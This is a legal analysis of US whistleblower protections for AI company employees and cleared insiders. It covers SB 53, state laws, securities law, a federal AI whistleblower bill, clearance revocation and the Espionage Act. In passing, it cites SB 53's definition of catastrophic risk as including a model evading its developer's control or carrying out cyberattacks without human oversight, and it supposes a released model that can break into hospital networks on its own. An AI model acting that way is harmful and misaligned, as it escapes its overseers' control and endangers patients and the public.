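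Leaks also make colleagues more guarded. Managers who expect their emails to be leaked to the press will invite fewer people to meetings and write less down, and safety staff may then miss information they need to notice a fault. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers, but sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have hidden from senior management. Their openness probably depends largely on whether they think the company will trace their remarks back to them. A leak investigation can therefore do harm even if it finds the right person, because employees who watched it may stop talking to evaluators as well as reporters.

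## US legal protection for AI company employees

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. An employee who discloses something about an AI model is therefore protected only if a statute covers that disclosure. California has such a statute for employees of frontier AI developers. New York and Illinois have general laws that cover some safety reports, and federal law mostly protects people who report fraud against investors.

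### What SB 53 lets employees report

SB 53 requires developers to publish and report certain risks, and it also added employee protections to California's Labor Code. Section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. It also forbids any policy or contract that prevents those disclosures, including nondisclosure agreements.

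A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. The Labor Code defines these incidents almost exactly as SB 53's reporting rules do, but also counts theft of model weights that causes only property loss.

That detail could considerably widen the group of covered employees. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research organisation LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights. Read narrowly, though, the term might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

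The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who is wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

"Catastrophic risk" is harder to satisfy than it sounds. The harm must pass SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in a single incident, and the model must contribute materially to it in one of three ways:

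- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

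LawAI gives examples of what this excludes. A risk of 49 deaths is too small. If a chatbot's advice could kill hundreds of people at different times, the deaths might not count as a single incident. A cyberattack that a criminal directs a model to carry out also falls outside the second category, however large it is. An engineer who finds that anyone can get a model to help with such attacks might therefore have no protection under this part of SB 53.

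### Where a covered employee can take a report

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI notes that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their own incident reports there.

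SB 53 does not protect disclosures to reporters or outside evaluators. This limit affects disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. As safety staff, the three were probably covered employees, and SB 53 could protect complaints they made to managers if they reasonably believed that a catastrophic risk was creating a specific danger. It would not protect messages to METR, an outside evaluator, merely because OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. SB 53 also does not protect evaluators' own staff from retaliation by the developer.

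Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director accused in the report.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use the process, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who honestly reports a weakly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who sent the report and dismisses them. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly bars the company from trying to find out. The company may be able to identify the sender quickly if, for example, only a dozen people can use the process and only two of them have seen a particular test.

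### Proving retaliation in California

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than it would be under ordinary rules. The employee has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then loses unless it can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the company cites an old breach of its email policy, for example, it would need good records of dismissing other people for the same thing.

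A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

The state's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's sales. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, because it could lead to damages and force the company to produce internal documents.

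Even if an employee follows every reporting rule and keeps their job, the model could stay in use. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### The employees SB 53 leaves out

Critics have mostly objected that the law covers too few people. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee quite narrow and says the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports a similar complaint from internet freedom advocates, who say lawmakers weakened the law until it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively.

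These critics are right that an engineer on the product team who learns that a model could help someone release a pathogen may have no protection for saying so, unless the company has also broken a law. But the older section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees it does not cover.

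The two laws work together because SB 53 created new legal duties for AI companies. LawAI points out that any employee can now report a breach of these duties, including the duty of large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. That duty is especially useful to employees because they can report a breach without estimating how many people the model might kill. For example, if a framework promises a particular test before each release and managers skip it, an employee can report that.

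Neither law covers independent contractors. AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of faults, so some of the people most likely to find a dangerous fault have no protection. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees.

Congress could also override SB 53. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have done so, although the company later promised to rewrite that part. Section 1102.5, a general employment law, would probably survive, but without SB 53 companies would have fewer AI-specific duties to break.

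### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's in two ways. It protects former employees and many independent contractors as well as current employees. It also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI says the law covers significant harm to even one person.

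An employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as an agency, a court or a legislature. Employees who go to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will not act. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

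The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq, it requires large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the state attorney general can sue those that do not. The Act does not itself ban retaliation, but it will help employees indirectly, because a company that hides an incident it should have reported will be breaking the law, and section 740 protects people who report that.

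In September 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through a secure online portal. James cited existing powers under data security and computer hacking laws, as well as the RAISE Act. The portal makes reporting easier but gives workers no new legal protection. For covered employees in California, SB 53 allows reports of catastrophic risk to "the Attorney General", but the term refers to California's attorney general. A report to New York's might qualify for protection only if it alleged lawbreaking.

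The Illinois Whistleblower Act, amended in January 2025, now protects employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They can report to government agencies, supervisors, senior officers or board members. Illinois thus joins New York, which Sayidali and colleagues name as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. However, employees usually depend on the law of the state where they work, and few frontier developers do most of their work in Illinois.

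| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| **California, section 1102.5** | All employees | Breaches of law |
| **New York, section 740** | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Breaches of law and specific dangers to the public |
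| **New York, RAISE Act** | Nobody directly, because it binds only developers | Not applicable |
| **Illinois, Whistleblower Act** | Employees | Breaches of law and specific dangers to employees or the public |

### Federal laws against defrauding investors

Congress has passed dozens of whistleblower laws, usually for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues say federal law generally doesn't protect private-sector employees who warn about AI safety. For example, they say it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body.

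Securities laws are the most likely to help an AI company employee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies and their subsidiaries from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. To bring a claim, an employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days. If the department takes more than 180 days to decide, the employee can go to federal court. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees do not have to prove that the company meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the company's action against them.

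Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect some outsiders. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the law's whistleblower protections to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies. Someone at an evaluation firm who found evidence that a listed AI company was deceiving investors could try to rely on that decision, though lower courts have often read it narrowly.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides double back pay and lets the employee sue directly in federal court. But the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers before he lost his job, so he could not use the law. An engineer who thinks a company is lying to investors about a model may therefore want to tell the SEC before, or at the same time as, telling a manager.

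Dodd-Frank can protect whistleblowers at private companies as well as listed ones. Private companies also sell shares to investors, and the SEC can pursue them for fraud, as it did with the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018.

SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports to the agency, applies to private companies as well as public ones. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking it in 2024. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The rule covers only reports to the SEC, so an agreement that blocks reports to a state attorney general but makes an exception for the SEC would not break it.

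### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

An employee who keeps their job can still be sued for revealing a trade secret. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives them immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade secret case.

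This immunity does not stop a company from firing the employee, and it does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or an outside evaluator, or reports of a danger that breaks no law. It may also fail to end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken company documents and given them to a lawyer asked a federal judge to dismiss the company's claim. The judge refused because the court did not yet know what all the documents were or how the employee meant to use them. An engineer who takes only the test results that show the suspected violation will have an easier time claiming the immunity than one who copies a whole drive.

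### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic filed its share registration publicly on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with registered shares or a duty to file public reports, so it probably did not protect Anthropic's staff until the listing. An employee dismissed in October for telling a manager about investor fraud would probably have needed to rely on another law.

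Section 1102.5 already protected staff in California who reported securities fraud to a manager or an agency. The listing adds a federal claim, which covers Anthropic employees in other states too. The federal claim also protects reports to members of Congress, and Anthropic cannot force it into private arbitration under an agreement signed beforehand.

The larger change may be that Anthropic now has to make regular public statements to investors, and false or misleading ones can break securities law. Anthropic warned in its registration document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a general warning does not always excuse silence about a specific event. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of user data as a mere possibility when Cambridge Analytica had already misused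 it. Similarly, if a listed AI company told investors that its safeguards might fail when it knew they already had, an employee could reasonably suspect a securities violation.

Some defects would still not be a matter for the SEC, because a fault could be dangerous to a small number of users but too minor to affect the share price.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would protect reports of danger without requiring a link to fraud. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, would ban retaliation for reporting either of two things:

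- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first definition is about theft, so it covers a badly protected server that holds model weights, but not a trick that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Most of the faults that worry safety researchers would have to count as AI violations to be covered.

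Sayidali and colleagues consider the "substantial and specific danger" standard the bill's defining feature, and note that courts have applied it to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's 50-casualty threshold. But it protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, which differ slightly from reports of the danger itself. If an engineer finds a serious fault and tells a manager the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond, so a strict judge might say that the engineer had not reported a violation. A court would probably try to avoid this result, since the bill is plainly meant to encourage internal reports, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger directly.

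The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including those outside the AI industry. A hospital technician, for example, could use it to report a dangerous diagnostic system. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act, but not reports to the press.

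An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to prove that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before going to court. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives workers 90 days to file. The six-year limit highlighted in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies only to the court case. An engineer who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer might already have missed the 90-day deadline.

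An employee who wins a claim under the bill would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose an engineer loses $300,000 in pay and $1.5 million in shares that would have vested. The engineer would receive $600,000 plus interest for the lost pay. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares. If it does not, the engineer would have to claim the shares as ordinary compensation, which the bill does not double.

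Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, so the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024 could not have overridden them. An employer also could not force the employee into arbitration first. The bill offers no rewards for whistleblowers.

### The bill's chances

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate record shows that the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups urged that committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

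In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 names no objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

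Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

If Congress does not pass S. 1792 before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), the bill will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It could do better next time, because Democrats will control both houses and the bill has had sponsors from both parties. But it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell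 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The laws applied to A, B and C

The table covers the ordinary, unclassified versions of the three test disclosures. It assumes the insider works where the law applies and reports to a recipient the law permits.

| Law | A: a defect | B: a sentience finding | C: a planned shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Protected if the engineer is a covered employee and the fault poses a catastrophic risk | Not protected | Not protected |
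| **California, section 1102.5** | Protected if the fault, or hiding it, breaks a law | Only if the company broke a law, such as by deceiving customers | Only if the withdrawal breaks a law |
| **New York and Illinois** | Protected if the fault seriously endangers people or breaks a law | Only if the finding also reveals lawbreaking or a danger to people | Only if the withdrawal breaks a law or endangers people |
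| **Sarbanes-Oxley** | Protected if a listed company is deceiving investors about the fault | Only if a listed company is deceiving investors | Only if a listed company is deceiving investors |
| **Dodd-Frank** | As above, but after a report to the SEC, and the company can be private | As above, after a report to the SEC | As above, after a report to the SEC |
| **Trade secret immunity** | Covers a confidential report of suspected lawbreaking | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant |
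| **S. 1792, if passed** | Protected if the company has not responded properly to the danger | Probably not protected | Protected only if the company ignores a specific danger or breaks federal law |

The engineer in A has the best chance of protection, but that chance depends on the fault and on where the engineer works. If the model gives expert help with biological weapons, a covered employee in California can rely on SB 53. If the model leaks users' private data, SB 53's catastrophic risk rule does not apply. But the leak may break a privacy or data security law, in which case section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. If the model encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, an engineer in New York or Illinois can report the danger itself, while one in California would have to identify a law that the company had broken.

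The employee in C normally has no protection, because retiring a product is neither illegal nor dangerous. If a hospital relies on the model for urgent care, New York law could protect a report to a supervisor or a health agency, but it would not protect a private warning to the hospital, even though that may be the quickest way to keep patients safe. Illinois law might protect that warning, because it also covers disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation under contract with the employer, provided that supervisor tells the employer. Legislators probably had staffing agencies in mind, though, and a judge might not extend the rule to customers.

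None of these laws clearly protects an employee who goes to a reporter, even in A. An engineer who wants the public to know about the fault is safer telling an agency and hoping that it acts or publishes.

### Why sentience findings usually fall outside

Even if the researcher in B could prove that the model was in pain, this would not show the kind of danger described in laws that protect reports of danger. Those laws cover threats to "public health or safety", and legislators wrote them with people in mind. SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and damage to property. A suffering model is not a member of the public, and its suffering does not damage anyone's property.

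Laws that protect people who report illegal conduct don't help employees who report a model's suffering either, because no American law makes it an offence to cause a model to suffer. By contrast, laboratory workers who report cruelty to dogs are reporting conduct that statutes forbid, so nobody has to decide whether dogs count as members of the public. Idaho and Utah have moved away from such protection for AI systems by denying them legal personhood.

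The researcher could look for a related violation to report. If the company had falsely denied finding signs of sentience, securities law might apply to what it told investors, and consumer protection law to what it told customers. Section 1102.5 would protect a report of either violation, but this protection depends on the company having lied, so the researcher would not have it if the company had said nothing.

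A finding might also show that the model is dangerous to people. The "pain axis" experiments would not be enough to show this, because the researchers had to steer the model artificially before it made harmful choices. The researcher in B would need evidence that something similar happens in ordinary use, and would then really be reporting a defect.

Legislators could protect these reports without deciding whether models can feel anything. A law could let researchers send specified kinds of results confidentially to a panel of outside experts, and forbid retaliation even if the panel disagreed with them. The law would have to define those results carefully, because otherwise almost any transcript in which a chatbot talks about its feelings could qualify. A company could make the same promise now in its whistleblowing policy. Some courts treat such policies as binding contracts, but employers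 often state in them that they are not, so whether a researcher can rely on a policy may depend on its wording.

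## US legal protection for people who hold classified information

SB 53 and New York's section 740 can protect an employee who reports a dangerous model, but neither lets anyone give classified information to an unauthorised person. Federal law protects people who disclose classified information only if they give it to an authorised recipient, usually an inspector general (a watchdog inside a government agency) or certain members of Congress. An insider who gives it to a reporter has no protection, even if the information reveals a crime.

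Under Executive Order 13526, people can normally receive classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do. A whistleblower law that allows disclosures to "supervisors" doesn't waive these conditions, so an engineer has to check that the supervisor meets them.

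The law gives more protection to people who disclose unclassified information. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making a parkway near Washington more dangerous. She lost her job, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the law protected her statements about traffic safety. She would not have had this protection if the government had classified the staffing figures.

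### Who can report to whom

The law that applies depends on who employs the insider and, for contractors, on which agency their employer works for. Every recipient in the table must also be entitled to see the information.

| Insider | Main law | Protected recipients | Where to complain of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian employee outside the intelligence agencies** | 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | Inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel, officials the agency designates and sometimes Congress | The Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board |
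| **Intelligence employee** | 50 U.S.C. 3234 and Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Supervisors, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees | The agency's inspector general, then a panel of inspectors general |
| **Employee of an intelligence contractor** | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Much the same as for intelligence employees | The agency's inspector general, then possibly a panel |
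| **Employee of another federal contractor** | 41 U.S.C. 4712 or 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Inspectors general, members of Congress, officials who oversee the contract and company managers who deal with misconduct | The agency's inspector general, then a federal court |

Under section 2302, as published on PocketLaw, civilian employees can take classified evidence to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources and methods. A scientist at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, probably couldn't take Congress a report based on the National Security Agency's benchmarks, because the NSA is an intelligence agency. The scientist could still go to the department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel.

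The bodies that protect these employees have become weaker. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and for much of that year the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule for moving an estimated 50,000 policy staff into a new job category, in which their own agencies would enforce their whistleblower protections.

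Intelligence staff have a separate system because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them and intelligence contractors a way to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress:

1. The insider reports the concern to an inspector general.
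2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't send it on, or misstates it, the insider can contact the committees directly after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

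Urgent concerns include serious abuses in intelligence activities and false statements to Congress, but not disagreements about policy. For example, an analyst who knows that officials told Congress an AI model had passed a test it failed has an urgent concern, but one who merely thinks agencies shouldn't use AI models to choose targets does not.

The 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbade it in 2012, and Congress wrote similar rules into section 3234 in 2014. In January 2018, Congress amended those rules to close gaps in the protection of contractors' employees. The section bars punishments such as demotion, suspension and dismissal, as ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* sets out, but gives employees no right to sue. The FBI has its own rules.

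### Contractors, and companies that may not be contractors

Employees of ordinary federal contractors have stronger rights. According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), section 4712 covers contractors to most civilian agencies and section 4701 covers those to the Defense Department and NASA. Both sections protect employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee generally has three years to complain to an inspector general and may later ask a jury for reinstatement and back pay. When Congress created these protections in 2013, it specified that they gave no new right to disclose classified information.

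Neither law applies to the intelligence agencies. This matters for AI because the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, an employee whose company tests models for it cannot use section 4701 and has to rely on section 3234, which does not provide for a jury trial.

Both sets of protections cover the employees of contractors, grantees and similar organisations, but an AI company that only takes part in the government's voluntary testing framework may not be a contractor. If a company lets the NSA examine a model under an unpaid agreement, a court might decide that neither set protects its staff. Outsiders cannot tell how likely this is because the White House has not released the framework's terms.

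Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, may also discourage contractors' staff from going to Congress. It requires contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials consider privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026), and comes ahead of an expected wave of investigations when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

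Executive Order 14438 doesn't mention employees, and it cannot override the statutes that let them report to Congress. But a company can lawfully retaliate if an official gives it a mandatory instruction that is within the official's legal authority, and National Law Review notes that no court has decided whether an instruction under the executive order could qualify. The company itself has less protection. Whistleblower law does not stop the government from cancelling a contract because the company answered Congress, according to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who calls the executive order clearly unconstitutional in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. An AI company that depends on federal work therefore has a financial reason to want its engineers to avoid congressional committees, though it cannot lawfully require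 this.

### How independent the inspectors general are

Most of these routes lead to an inspector general, whom the President can often dismiss. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

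Complaints can also stall after they reach an inspector general. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. Trump dismissed the inspector general the next year. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

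That change did not prevent another long delay. According to the Wall Street Journal, an intelligence official complained in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, but the complaint reached congressional leaders only in February 2026, after a dispute over how to share such highly classified material. A credible complaint is supposed to reach Congress within about three weeks, but an engineer worried about a model already in public use cannot rely on that.

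Section 3234 also protects disclosures made directly to an intelligence committee. But presidents of both parties have maintained that employees need authorisation before they give classified information to Congress, so an insider who skips the inspector general takes a greater risk.

### A cleared engineer with a classified test result

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a security clearance and reads an NSA assessment that one of the company's released models can break into a common type of hospital network on its own. The engineer wants the company to withdraw the model.

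The engineer can tell a manager only if the manager has the right clearance and needs the information. A company that handles classified material must have a cleared senior manager and a cleared security officer, so the engineer should have someone to tell. The board is harder to inform, because a company can formally exclude directors from classified information instead of getting clearances for them, and some directors may be foreign investors. The board might then have to decide whether to withdraw the company's most profitable model on a cleared executive's advice, without learning the reason.

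The engineer also cannot safely hint at what the NSA found. Asking an uncleared colleague to test the model against hospital networks the morning after a classified briefing could reveal the finding. The engineer could avoid this problem by asking the agency for an unclassified summary that the company's testers can use. Agencies often prepare such summaries to warn private companies about cyberattacks.

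In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or a designated official share classified information with people who are not normally eligible to receive it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The official could use this power to warn the hospitals or the full board. The engineer can request the disclosure but cannot authorize it.

If the agency does nothing, the engineer can go to the NSA's inspector general, the intelligence community's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Even with these recipients, the engineer must share the assessment in a secure room or over a secure network, not by ordinary email. A private lawyer usually has no clearance, so unless the government approves the lawyer's access, the engineer can describe the problem only in unclassified terms.

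California's attorney general and outside evaluators such as METR are not authorised by default to receive classified information. SB 53 cannot change that for the attorney general, because a state law cannot authorise disclosure of federal secrets. The engineer may still be able to report the company's own test results to the state if the report leaves out everything from the NSA.

None of the permitted recipients can simply order the company to withdraw the model. An inspector general can investigate how the agency handled the danger, and a committee can question officials and the company in private. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But officials can leave the model available, and the engineer would then have no lawful way to tell the public what the assessment found.

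### Losing a clearance

The government can punish an insider by revoking their clearance, and courts seldom review its reasons. The Navy dismissed Thomas Egan from his job at a submarine base after denying him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The Board could review only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures. The Court also said that nobody has a right to a clearance.

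Judges have since applied *Egan* to many claims that the government revoked a clearance out of discrimination or revenge. An official who wants to punish a whistleblower therefore has a reason to target the whistleblower's clearance rather than their job. According to 2006 congressional testimony posted by the Federation of American Scientists, losing a clearance automatically ends any federal job that requires one and can shut intelligence staff out of their field.

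Congress barred officials, in section 3341(j), from revoking or suspending a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. Since 2018 the section has also covered contractors' employees. Presidential Policy Directive 19 covers such retaliation too. The inspectors general's guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* tells people to take complaints to their agency's inspector general. They can appeal to a panel of other inspectors general, but section 3341(j) gives them no right to go to court.

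*Egan* has limits. In December 2025 a federal district judge blocked the Trump administration from enforcing its revocation of the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. The judge distinguished punishing someone for representing unwelcome clients from individually assessing whether someone can be trusted with secrets, which courts leave to the executive branch. Few whistleblowers will have such clear evidence that a revocation was meant as punishment.

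Losing a clearance may harm the engineer in the hospital example less than it would harm a career intelligence officer, because most jobs at AI companies don't require one. The company could move the engineer to unclassified work. But it could also dismiss the engineer on the grounds that the role required a clearance, and a judge could not easily examine why the engineer lost it.

### The Espionage Act and prepublication review

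People who give classified information to the press can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793(d) makes it a crime for someone who lawfully has national defence information to wilfully give it to a person who isn't entitled to it. Section 793(e) applies to people who were never authorised to have the information, which could include an uncleared colleague who passes it on. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 798, covers classified information about codes and intercepted communications, so it could apply to some of the NSA's tests.

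The Espionage Act is older than the modern classification system, and a "Secret" stamp does not by itself prove a violation of section 793. Prosecutors must show that the information related to the national defence and that the government had closely held it. If the defendant passed on information in conversation rather than handing over a document, prosecutors must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

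The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, said he gave satellite photographs to a magazine to alert Americans to a Soviet naval build-up, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988. Motive can still affect the sentence. Daniel Hale, who gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes, pleaded guilty in 2021 and explained his reasons to the judge at sentencing. He received 45 months in prison, well below what prosecutors requested.

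An insider who wants to publish lawfully may first need the government's permission. People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely guarded intelligence, sign a lifelong agreement to submit relevant writing for prepublication review, in which officials remove anything classified. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from it.

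The ordinary agreement for people with a Secret clearance requires them to check whether information is classified if they are unsure, but not to submit everything they write on the subject for review. An engineer who wants to publish the company's own findings might still submit them, because approval would make a prosecution much less likely. But a review can take months, and the engineer has to show the government exactly what they plan to publish.

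### Two leak prosecutions from 2026

The Justice Department has continued to prosecute people for leaks to journalists, including Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman. Their cases don't involve AI, and neither man has been convicted.

The Justice Department says Perez-Lugones, a Navy veteran, had worked as a systems engineer for a government contractor since at least 2002. Prosecutors allege that he photographed or copied classified reports and sent them through an encrypted app to Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, between October 2025 and January 2026. Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention* reports that investigators found a document marked "SECRET" in a lunch box in his car.

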